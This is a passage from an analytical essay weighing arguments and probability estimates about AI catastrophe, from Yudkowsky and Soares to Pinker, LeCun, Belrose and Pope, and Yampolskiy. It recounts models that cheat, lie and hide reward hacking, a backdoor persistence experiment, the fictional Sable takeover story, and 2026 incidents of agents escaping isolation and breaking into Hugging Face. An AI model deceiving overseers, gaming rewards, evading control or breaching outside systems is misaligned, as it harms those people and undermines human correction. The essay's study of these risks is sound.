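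Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger on philosophy and effective altruism, gives ordinary training a 70% chance of preventing catastrophic misalignment (an AI having aims that lead to disaster). In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. He argues that this should produce a system people like, and that existing models are friendly.

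*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* answers that RLHF rewards whatever the raters approve of. If slaveholders had done the rating, the system would have learned to defend slavery. RLHF also pushes a system toward flattery when the truth is unwelcome, and the system learns the noise and bias in its training data along with the intended lesson. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which reduces the dependence on raters, but the MIRI researcher then asks whether Claude has the right view of population ethics and how anyone would know. That seems too high a standard for this argument, because a system can be confused about population ethics and still refrain from killing everyone.

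The most relevant recent evidence comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, later headed safety at the U.S. government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

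This partly supports both sides. Developers wanted good work, but training produced a desire for high scores instead. That desire is still roughly what they trained for, and it is easy to predict. Christiano's account does not support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict". The evidence now makes it likely that training often produces unintended aims, but it does not show that those aims will nearly always be deadly.

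### Aims that separate as a system gets stronger

The third premise is that two aims that lead to the same behavior in the limited setting of training can lead to very different behavior once a system becomes far more capable and has more choices. A taste for sugar helped people find fruit but became a problem when they could build supermarkets. In the passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

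Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that a very intelligent system would work out for itself that it ought to be kind. They rely on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any aim. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who began worrying about AI later than they did and admires their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the thesis one of the "crucial underpinnings" of their case in his piece of the same name. But the thesis is only about which systems can exist, so it doesn't establish how often training will produce a brilliant system with a terrible aim.

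The supplement gets from there to "vanishingly unlikely" partly by counting possible goals. Many goals would make an AI act friendly, and most would turn out badly if a powerful system pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. There are many possible motives for this, and perhaps most are not generous, but nobody concludes that the coworker is probably trying to poison people.

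The cookie example exposes a flaw, because the number of goals someone can list has no bearing on how often training produces each of them. But it isn't a complete answer. People trust the coworker because they have long experience of human motives. Developers trained the chatbot to sound friendly, so it would sound friendly whether or not its aims were good. Its manner is therefore weak evidence for either side and can't support an extreme probability.

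Researchers may also find better methods before superintelligence arrives, and Kraus thinks using AI to speed up this research is perhaps the strongest reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to find a solution on its own would already be too smart and dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Their reply works only if there is almost no stage at which AI is good enough to help and still safe enough to use. They may be right, but Kraus finds such a stage hard to rule out, and their argument does not seem to justify ruling it out with 99% confidence. Christiano says nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes, which is a much weaker claim than saying none of them will work.

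### Why an AI with the wrong aims would kill people

In his conversation with Phillips for the *Spectator*, Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that anything smarter than people must in principle destroy them. The fourth premise is that people would be in the way of a superintelligence with almost any large aim. It could use more energy and materials, and it would do better if nobody could switch it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with different final goals come to pursue the same intermediate ones. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and people die as a side effect, which doesn't require the AI to hate them.

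Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, objects that the idea is too vague to have predicted much, and that sweeping predictions made before anyone had data have seldom come true. Arepo disclaims expertise, and had recently spent perhaps 200 to 300 hours studying technical AI safety. The poor record of similar predictions is a weak argument, since it depends on which predictions one counts as similar. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because the premise assumes that an AI will look for the best possible way to achieve its aim, and a system that settles for a good enough result has little reason to cover a planet in solar panels.

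Near-certain doom therefore requires that the AI's aims be open-ended and that it care hardly at all about people. The second requirement is strict, since a superintelligence that placed even a slight value on human life, perhaps learned from human writing, could leave people the Earth and take its resources from elsewhere, in which case they would survive but have no control over their future.

That outcome would refute the claim that everyone dies, but it would still be a catastrophe because people would be permanently disempowered. The argument therefore supports a higher probability of catastrophe than of extinction, although Yudkowsky and Soares defend the extinction claim.

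### Who would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, so a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person. It could copy itself in minutes and use science nobody has discovered yet. Their "best wild guess" is that it would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", after which it could design living things to serve as its factories.

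Understanding AI's reviewer considers this the weakest part of the case. He points out that the book calls some systems, such as evolution, too complex for anyone to predict, however clever, but also says an AI would master biology within days. He thinks living things, wars and elections will always surprise even the smartest planner, so an AI would have to run real experiments, which take time and go wrong.

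Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their supplement that a superintelligence would use simulations, extract more from existing data, build wide safety margins into its inventions and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. Their view also isn't strictly contradictory, since engineers produced ChatGPT without understanding it. But that took years of trial and error and enormous amounts of equipment. If an AI had to develop weapons in the same way, people would have more time to notice.

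The reviewer also rejects the comparison with chess, where both players see the whole board and begin with equal forces. He argues that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. He adds that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge. This example proves little, because Fermi and Turing were not trying to take power.

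His most interesting objection is that people would have AI too. A person can match a chess program by playing the moves chosen by a copy of it. Similarly, a rogue superintelligence would have to defeat humans advised by the second-best AI, which might be only a few months behind. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to align those other systems either, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another. This reply works only if the third premise holds for nearly every powerful system. If companies managed to align even some of them, the two sides would be much more closely matched.

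Kraus finds several places in the Sable story where people could have stopped the AI. Its developers do no real safety testing, and they carry on when Sable starts reasoning in a language they can't read. Nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out, although by then Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would have made most of Sable's steps harder, and cheaper AI models could have monitored its messages.

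The story shows one way humanity could lose, with people making nearly every mistake available to them. Still, a system smarter than all of humanity together would probably find some way to win if it kept trying. Most of the doubt is about weaker systems, which might attempt a takeover before they were ready and get caught.

### No second try

Yudkowsky and Soares differ most from other people who worry about AI on the sixth premise. They divide history into a time before an AI could kill everyone and a time after. In the first period, AI is too weak to resist correction, so engineers can test their methods and repair their mistakes. In the second, an attempt to kill everyone would succeed, so the methods must already work, even though engineers can test them only in the first period.

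The book offers three comparisons. A space probe may reveal a defect only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can accelerate faster than its operators can respond. Someone defending a computer network has to withstand an intelligent attacker searching for a single flaw. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but plenty of space probes have worked and most reactors have not exploded, so the comparisons fall well short of showing that failure is nearly certain.

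Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between before and after. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but people can still correct them. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's language models became much more controllable without anyone discovering a single solution to alignment. The company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

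In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond with a story about people who enslave young dragons. Whether the dragons grow quickly or slowly makes little difference, because once grown "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, but this misses the point of the story. A creature that behaves well because it is weak will pass every test until it is strong enough to stop behaving, so slow growth lets its owners run more tests but doesn't make the tests more informative.

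So the speed of progress does not settle the dispute. It also matters whether AI systems behave well during the middle period because they have good aims or because they have no opportunity to behave badly. This is why Christiano's finding about cheating is worrying. If developers correct only the cheating they catch, training may favor the kind they miss, and repeated correction would then make systems look safer than they are. The usual method of improving technology could plausibly fail this way. But the models only sometimes respond to penalties like this, and researchers have caught at least some of the cleverer cheating.

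The middle period might also be short. Bensinger and colleagues point out that within about a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. However, Go has fixed rules and a program can practice by playing itself millions of times, whereas an AI has no similar way to practice seizing power from governments.

Kraus adds that society will change before superintelligence arrives. Job losses, scams or a serious attack could alarm the public and lead to stricter laws. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it, saying that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". They nevertheless propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and stop all research that could lead to superintelligence, which would require humanity to respond very well. If a frightened public brought about such a ban, Yudkowsky's 99.5% estimate would be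 wrong, but the book's thesis would be unaffected because nobody would have built superintelligence.

### From an argument to a number

Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk by multiplying his probabilities that each successive safeguard would fail. Each probability in the table assumes that the safeguards above it have failed.

| What might prevent catastrophe | His probability that it does | Risk remaining |
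|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds such systems | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces safe aims | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near-misses lead people to shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The book's thesis assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, so the first row does not apply to it, but leaving that row out raises his result only to 2.9%. MIRI researchers distrust this kind of multiplication, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy. He calls himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he still thinks a 2.6% risk is insane to accept. He also puts the chance of a catastrophe from people misusing AI at about 8%, which brings his total to around 10%, well above near-zero risk.

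By the same arithmetic, the book's argument is nearly certain to hold only if each premise is nearly certain. Suppose everyone accepts the first premise and each of the other five has a 90% probability, given the ones before it. The whole argument then has a probability of 59%. To reach 95%, each of the five needs about 99%, and to reach 99.5%, each needs about 99.9%.

*Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defends the book against the charge of overconfidence in an unusual way. According to the MIRI researcher, the book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. His own pessimism, and that of Yudkowsky and Soares, comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as the three of them has made a mistake, because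 after one book on a controversial subject "you should not wind up extremely confident".

This is a reasonable defense of the book, since proponents do not decide how much weight their own theories deserve. But anyone who makes it can no longer cite the book as support for the extreme number. That support would have to come from MIRI's years of failed attempts, which outsiders can assess only as far as the researchers have documented them. Failed attempts are also weaker evidence when few people took part. Shariatmadari writes that Yudkowsky's figure might reflect "hysterical monomania" or an especially thorough engagement with the problem, and a reader can't tell which from the figure alone.

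Gowers responded much as the MIRI researcher thinks a newcomer should. He had avoided the book, partly because he feared that reading it might leave him with moral duties, but then read it within 24 hours and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect. He had already agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be, rather than because he was greatly alarmed. Gowers wants people to take the danger seriously but says he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position.

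Christiano accepts much more of the argument and is far more alarmed, but he still puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

### The five questions

Yudkowsky and Soares explain how training could produce the wrong aims, why a system pursuing those aims might eliminate people, and why people might be unable to correct it. Because they spell out these steps, critics have been able to identify which ones they reject.

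The mechanism supports a substantial probability of catastrophe but not 95%. The premises about training and testing have gained support since the book came out, mostly from evidence that models pursue high scores and hide cheating. The claims that dangerous aims are almost inevitable and that no alignment method will arrive in time still depend mainly on analogies. Even people who find every premise likely should therefore assign this theory's branch a lower probability of catastrophe than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

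Barnett and colleagues complain that the chapter on misaligned aims contains a dialogue between aliens and a tale about an invented company, but effectively no empirical research. The six real cases are in the supplement. The best rival theory is that developers will keep finding and fixing faults as AI improves. The dragon story identifies a possible weakness in this theory but doesn't measure how serious it is, and critics haven't measured it either. GPT-5 follows instructions better than GPT-1, but that is weak evidence of how a system that could gain by disobeying would behave.

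The case is weakest on what evidence should lower its weight. The MIRI researcher writes that even if tests found no misbehavior and everything seemed fine, he would not believe that language models are aligned, which makes it hard for good news to count. But Barnett and colleagues go too far when they call the theory unfalsifiable. They also say that it would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting, and that this rarely if ever happens, which would make it a theory with a failed prediction, not an unfalsifiable one. They wrote in November 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The theory's defenders could make it easier to test by saying in advance what would change their minds. For instance, they might agree to lower their estimate if models several generations from now stopped cheating when penalized and interpretability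 researchers confirmed that the models had not simply learned to hide it.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict a clearly defined outcome, that everyone dies, but the condition for it is less precise. Two people who accept the thesis could disagree about whether a system built in 2035 with much better interpretability still counts as "remotely like" present methods, and so about whether the thesis applies to it.

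## Pinker, LeCun, Belrose and Pope: machines are designed and can be kept under control

Some people who consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely argue that nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence. Others accept that AI may become very capable but think people will stay in charge of it. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, bases this second view on what intelligence is and how engineers work. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to replace today's language models with a design that has its limits built in. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, argued in 2023 that ordinary training already gives developers more control over an AI than anyone has over a person.

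LeCun disagrees with Belrose and Pope about today's systems. He thinks nobody can make large language models reliably safe, whereas most of their evidence that AI can be controlled comes from those models.

### Intelligence as a mechanism

In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined because he thinks such debates are a poor way to find the truth, and set out his views in an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*. Alexander replied, and in November Pinker (2026) continued the argument at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

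According to the passage Alexander quotes from the letter, people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power. They draw a line from animals through dull and clever people to machines, and extend it to omniscience. Pinker thinks of intelligence instead as machinery that handles certain kinds of problem well and other kinds badly. In his view it also needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting.

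If he is right, a machine that reasons a thousand times faster than a chemist will not find new drugs a thousand times faster, because somebody still has to run the trials. Understanding AI's reviewer raised the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's guess about DNA.

Pinker has also criticized the form of the argument for doom. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that its supporters start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". Fairly ordinary doubts about each assumption can lead to a near-zero estimate. If an argument needs five premises and each has a 40% probability given the ones before it, the whole argument has a probability of about 1%. But the probability of catastrophe is that low only if every premise is necessary and no other route leads to catastrophe.

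### Alexander's reply

In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania suggests that arguments over g may have led people to imagine a single scale of intelligence running across species and on to machines. Psychologists use g, the general factor, to summarize the pattern that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

Alexander thinks the scale is real enough. He points out that Pinker himself has defended g in humans, and that researchers have found similar factors in rats, primates and birds. By his account, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores, on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. The research group Epoch combines many such tests into one index, which Alexander compares to an IQ score.

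Alexander also recalls Pinker's predictions. Pinker was already doubtful in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 Alexander predicted that larger models would stop failing at problems such as adding one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they would keep failing, but GPT-4 solved such problems easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander concludes that people should expect each generation of models to be better than the last, because nobody has a good argument that progress will stop at any particular level.

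Pinker has conceded part of this by admitting that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report that relays The Decoder's account of the letter.

His record is a good reason to discount his forecasts of what AI will be unable to do. But the general factor is weaker evidence than it looks. If researchers tested children aged four to sixteen on running, reading and arithmetic, a single factor would explain most of the differences, because older children do better at all three, even though running and reading are separate abilities. AI models vary widely in size and training, so their scores would probably rise together in much the same way.

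That may be enough for Alexander, who needs only the claim that more training improves many abilities at once. He grants that AI is uneven, but expects it to eventually beat people even at the things it does worst if it keeps improving. He also cites a joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues that purports to prove no machine can be larger than a human, since every object is big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person.

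That is a fair reply to the claim that "more intelligent" has no meaning. But whether an AI could overpower humanity depends on particular abilities and on what it has had the chance to learn, just as whether a cruise ship can pass under a bridge depends on its height. We can't infer from the benchmark factor how many experiments a machine would need before it could build a weapon. Pinker's point about knowledge therefore still holds, but it supports less than he wants, because an AI does not have to be omniscient to be dangerous, and it could read the results of everyone else's experiments.

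### No desire to rule

Pinker also argues that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. IT之家 reports that his example is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker traced the desire to dominate to natural selection among competing animals, so nobody has to put it into a machine. He also argued that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means. On this view, a machine that tried to destroy the world because someone had asked for paperclips would be too stupid to succeed.

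Language models are evidence for his view of understanding. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get more paperclips for the office will get sensible advice about suppliers. Early warnings about AI often described a machine that took its instructions absurdly literally, and today's systems seldom fail in that way.

But a system can understand what people want and still do something else. Pinker separates intelligence from goals, which is very close to the orthogonality thesis that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. On this view, intelligence brings neither a desire to dominate nor kindness, so whether an AI has either depends on its training. The argument for doom also does not require an AI to love power, because almost any large aim would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

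Pinker's better answer is that a system with many goals, including respect for what its users want, would have little reason to sacrifice everything to one of them. This is plausible, but how well training instills such goals is an empirical question. The argument alone is not enough to establish a probability of 1%.

### Bridges, drugs and reckless companies

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker expected developers to build AI gradually, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with other technologies. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers have no separate name for bridges that don't fall down. But Russell is one of the most prominent people warning about AI, and he wants his own field to reach that standard.

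A bridge is an awkward comparison because its designer can calculate the load on each part, and nobody can do the equivalent for a neural network. Medicine is a closer one. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, mentions drugs that work although nobody knows why. Doctors can use them fairly safely because companies test them on many patients and regulators can refuse to approve them. Pinker's argument therefore depends on engineers testing a network honestly and on the tests revealing what it will do later, even if engineers don't understand every number in it. The tests might not reveal this, because an AI, unlike a drug, might behave well during a trial in order to get approval.

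His argument also depends on companies being careful, and he has changed his mind about whether they are. According to IT之家, he admits that he did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products, and he finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the group that had warned about it. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He recommends careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight, legal responsibility and human control.

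These proposals are sensible, but they change what his argument can support. In 2018 he predicted that engineers would make AI safe as a matter of course, but by 2026 he was recommending that they be required to. Readers who agree with every recommendation still have to ask how likely companies and governments are to follow it.

Pinker gives no probability of catastrophe in the arguments that Alexander quotes or that IT之家 reports. Someone who calls a danger exaggerated might put it at 0.1%, or at 5% if other people have been claiming 20%. Listing him in a table of estimates at 1% or any other figure would therefore be wrong.

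Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and compares this with the odds that Marco Rubio will win the 2028 Republican nomination. He also makes fun of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped write, by pointing out that 2027 was then about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes from it, the AI kills people in mid-2030. Even if Alexander were right about everything he and Pinker dispute, near-certain doom would be no more credible, because Alexander himself is far from certain of doom.

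### LeCun's asteroid

LeCun has compared the chance that AI will wipe out humanity with the chance that an asteroid will. Lists of experts' estimates usually put his below 0.01% and give this comparison as the explanation. If that figure is accurate, it is the lowest widely circulated estimate from any leading AI researcher.

The asteroid comparison does not quite match the 0.01% figure. Asteroids about ten kilometers across, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which is about a one-in-a-million (0.0001%) chance per century. That is a hundred times lower than 0.01%. Both numbers are tiny, so the gap hardly matters in a casual remark, but it would matter in a logic tree, where someone has to write down one of them.

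Astronomers can also support their figure by dating craters, counting the objects whose orbits cross the Earth's and calculating where the large ones will be for decades to come. Nobody has comparable evidence for advanced AI, so LeCun's comparison with an asteroid illustrates his confidence without justifying it.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, uses a similar comparison. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he says he can't rule out that AI will wipe out humanity, but puts it in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow. He thinks people fear it mainly because of science fiction. That may explain why some people are afraid, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

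### Guardrails that the system cannot change

LeCun's argument is about design. He has long maintained that language models, which produce text one small piece at a time, will not lead to human-level intelligence and that nobody can fully control them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described a different kind of system, which he now calls objective-driven AI.

Before it acts, such a system uses an internal model of the world to predict the outcome of each possible plan. It gives each outcome a penalty for falling short of the task, and guardrails add a further penalty for harm. The system searches for the plan with the lowest total penalty and carries it out. Designers fix the basic penalties in advance, and the system cannot alter them by learning.

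Suppose a kitchen robot can fetch a knife by a short path that passes close to a child or by a longer one that does not. The short path takes 2 units of time and the long one 5, but the guardrail adds a penalty of 100 for carrying a blade near a person. The robot compares 102 with 5 and takes the long path. It does so because of how its planner scores the paths, not because praise taught it that people like careful robots. The planner never chooses the dangerous path as long as the scores are right and its predictions are accurate.

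This mechanism would remove one of the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. If designers write the objective directly, they don't have to guess which of many possible aims training has produced. A fixed cost function would also be easier to inspect than billions of learned numbers.

The difficulty then lies in defining the guardrails. A designer can define "a blade within a meter of a person" fairly precisely, but not "harm to society". To recognize broader harms, the system would probably need another trained network, which could make errors nobody had noticed. A powerful planner makes this worse because it searches through huge numbers of plans for the one that scores best. If the guardrail mistakenly rates a harmful plan as safe, a thorough search is likely to find it. The robot's model of the world can also be wrong, so a plan it predicts to be safe may cause harm.

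Nobody has yet built such a system with near-human abilities, so these problems may be manageable. But LeCun's design lowers the risk only if developers adopt it, and most leading companies are still building on the language models he considers uncontrollable. To justify an estimate of 0.01%, he also has to be almost certain that those models will never become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or that their makers will abandon them first.

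### Belrose and Pope: access to every weight

Belrose and Pope were more optimistic about the systems that already existed. In their essay "AI is easy to control", published in late 2023, they compared training an AI with raising a child, as Barnett and colleagues did two years later. Parents can't see or change the connections in a child's brain. They can only set an example and hand out rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. But developers can read and change any number in a neural network.

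The numbers are called weights. At each step of gradient descent, the training program applies one rule to all of them, in which the slope is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

Byrnes quotes several conclusions that Belrose and Pope drew from this. If an AI were secretly planning murder, they argued, gradient descent would take apart the circuits doing the planning and reuse them for something that improved performance. Developers can also control what the system sees during training. Unlike a psychologist studying a person, they can repeat an experiment thousands of times and reset the system's memory each time, so it never learns from having been tested.

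They extended the argument to superhuman AI by proposing that each controllable generation would help people control the next. If this worked every time, people would never face an AI far beyond their ability to supervise. It would also provide the gradual path that Yudkowsky and Soares consider too dangerous to rely on.

Byrnes accepts that developers have access to every weight in a language model, but thinks people on both sides make too much of this, because nobody can understand a model just by reading its weights. If a model reliably answers "apple" and someone asks why it did not answer "banana", finding a satisfying explanation might take decades. Developers can still train such a model effectively, but they have to judge the result largely by its behavior.

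This weakens the claim about secret plans. Gradient descent responds to errors in training, so it removes a hidden plan only if that improves the system's results. The plan may disappear if it takes up capacity that the system could use better. If the plan has almost no effect on the results, the gradient for the weights that encode it may be close to zero, and training will then barely change them. And if a system does well in training because it is waiting for a chance to carry out the plan, training could strengthen the plan.

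Researchers at Anthropic tested part of this soon after the essay appeared. They deliberately trained models to behave badly when they saw a particular trigger, then gave them standard safety training, which often failed to remove the bad behavior. This counts against the idea that training automatically removes hidden bad behavior, but the researchers had planted the behavior themselves, so the experiment does not show how often it would arise on its own.

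Byrnes also doubts the comparison with children, because children are born with social instincts. The same problem weakens Barnett and colleagues' version of the comparison. He thinks parenting has about as little to do with a child's decency as with its four-chambered heart.

### The kind of AI the essay was about

Byrnes finds much of the optimism fairly plausible for future systems trained like the language models of 2023. But he expects the most powerful AI to work more like a brain and keep changing its own weights as it thinks. After a morning reading the newspaper, it would no longer be quite the same AI its developers had tested. He asked Belrose and Pope to say in advance that their essay does not apply to any AI trained in a substantially different way.

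Belrose refused, answering that the argument holds for any system whose weights developers can adjust directly. She added that developers could include continual learning in their experiments by letting the system learn in many environments and observing the results. This is a reasonable reply about what developers could do, but it is less convincing as an assurance that they would find every dangerous change, since an AI at work may encounter situations that nobody thought to include in the experiments.

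Training has since changed in a way neither of them emphasized. Companies still use gradient descent, but they now rely much more on rewarding models for completing long tasks. The models Christiano describes as cheating to get high scores were trained this way. Developers had full access to those models' weights too, and so far this has let them keep correcting the cheating but not prevent it.

MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* uses a different case, in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and Elon Musk complained that adjusting its written instructions had not worked. This is weaker evidence against Belrose and Pope than MIRI suggests, because written instructions leave the weights unchanged, and Belrose and Pope would have recommended more training. The case does show that a large company may release a system before discovering which method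 of control it needed.

Byrnes reports that Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from future AI at about 1%, which they called "a tail risk worth considering". Belrose has explained that this excludes catastrophes caused by people misusing AI. That is a large exclusion by the estimates of Bentham's Bulldog, who put the risk from misuse at about 8% and the risk from misaligned AI at only 2.6%. The 1% is therefore not comparable with estimates of the total risk from AI.

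### What AI agents did in 2026

Until July 2026, both sides of this debate had to argue about hypothetical incidents. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes how, that month, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to coordinate in ways the company had not anticipated. They broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

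Anthropic disclosed that its agents, like OpenAI's, took unauthorized actions on real systems that year. As far as the companies have revealed, no incident came near a catastrophe or left an AI permanently outside human control.

The July incident bears on Pinker's argument about dominance. In his conversation with Kaplan, Mounk says the agents went looking for answers and hints that would help them do well on a test. Nothing about that suggests a lust for power, so Pinker was right that such a system need not have one. But the agents still attacked another company, pursuing a narrow goal past limits that any engineer would have recognized. That behavior is closer to the paperclip story than one would expect from Pinker's account of intelligence.

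The premise that engineers build in safety also looks weaker, because the developers tried to isolate the agents and didn't notice when the isolation failed. This is a problem for Belrose and Pope too. They were right that OpenAI could inspect every weight, but a company has to know that something is wrong before it looks.

The incident did not undermine other parts of the low-risk case. The agents still needed the knowledge and equipment that Pinker describes, and breaking into a computer network is much less than defeating every government. LeCun could reasonably say that the incident involved the kind of AI he had been warning people not to trust. It is not evidence about how a system with fixed guardrails would behave, because nobody was using one.

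In July, after reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies put their names to a public appeal for Washington to back ways of controlling how fast AI advances (Fortune, 2026). Singal notes that OpenAI later decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. Pinker could cite both reactions as signs that developers learn from failures. A pessimist could answer that they learned only because this failure was small enough to survive and Hugging Face caught it.

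Someone who began with a near-zero estimate of the risk of catastrophe should raise her estimate slightly. If she started at 1% and considers an incident like this three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, her estimate should rise to about 3%. If she thinks careless testing would produce such incidents equally often in both worlds, it should stay at 1%.

### From "can be safe" to "will be safe"

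All three versions of the low-risk case include a mechanism. Belrose and Pope describe theirs most precisely, and critics can test it by looking for hidden aims that survive training. LeCun's would be weaker if language models became clearly able to cause a disaster, or if the guardrails failed in a working system built to his design. Pinker has already revised his views of language models and the companies that sell them, though he still considers the risk of extinction exaggerated.

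They are less clear about which outcomes they mean. Belrose and Pope leave out misuse, LeCun gives no time period for his asteroid comparison, and Pinker doesn't put a number on the risk. The best rival theory, that training rewards good behavior without producing good aims, has also gained some evidence since 2023.

The largest gap in the argument is that even if people can build a safe machine, some who build a powerful one may not make it safe. Byrnes grants Belrose and Pope an easy technical solution for the sake of argument and still expects trouble. Someone may want a machine that cares intensely about winning a war or making money. Others may think it wrong to create an intelligent being with no aims of its own, trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or want to see what happens. A few welcome the replacement of humanity. Byrnes is pessimistic about the result but calls it very uncertain,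 and he does not think a careful person could put the risk as low as 1%.

Suppose companies and governments build 100 very powerful systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is about 63%. To keep that chance at 1%, each system would need a failure rate of about one in 10,000.

An escaped system still has to defeat those trying to stop it. Belrose points out that decent people have kept dangerous people more or less in check for thousands of years, and expects good AI systems to do the same to rogue ones. If defenders stop 99 of every 100 escaped systems, the total risk in the example falls back to about 1%. Near-zero risk is therefore possible even when some developers are careless.

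But defenders would then have to be that good, and the historical evidence is mixed. Societies have usually contained individual criminals, but some have fallen to invaders with better weapons. The failures also might not be independent, because if most companies train their systems in the same way, a fault in one could be present in the others, including those meant for defense.

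## Two impossibility arguments: machines that cannot be controlled and machines that cannot be built

Yudkowsky, Pinker and their critics mostly argue about what is likely, but two other arguments rest on claims about what is impossible. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can control a superintelligence, so building one will almost certainly end in catastrophe. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence, so people have no reason to fear that one will take over.

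A real proof would be the best possible support for an extreme number. It matters, then, exactly what anyone has proved.

### "Keep adding nines"

Yampolskiy's figure varies with the source. Business Insider reported in June 2024 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a hundred years at 99.9%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99% with no time limit, and some lists of estimates go as high as 99.999999%.

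At least once, an interviewer chose the hundred-year timeframe. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilization, Yampolskiy asks "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman suggests a century. In Digital Disruption's interview *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asks whether 99.99% is missing a couple of nines. "Keep adding nines," Yampolskiy replies. He says he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own, and that each of them logically adds another nine.

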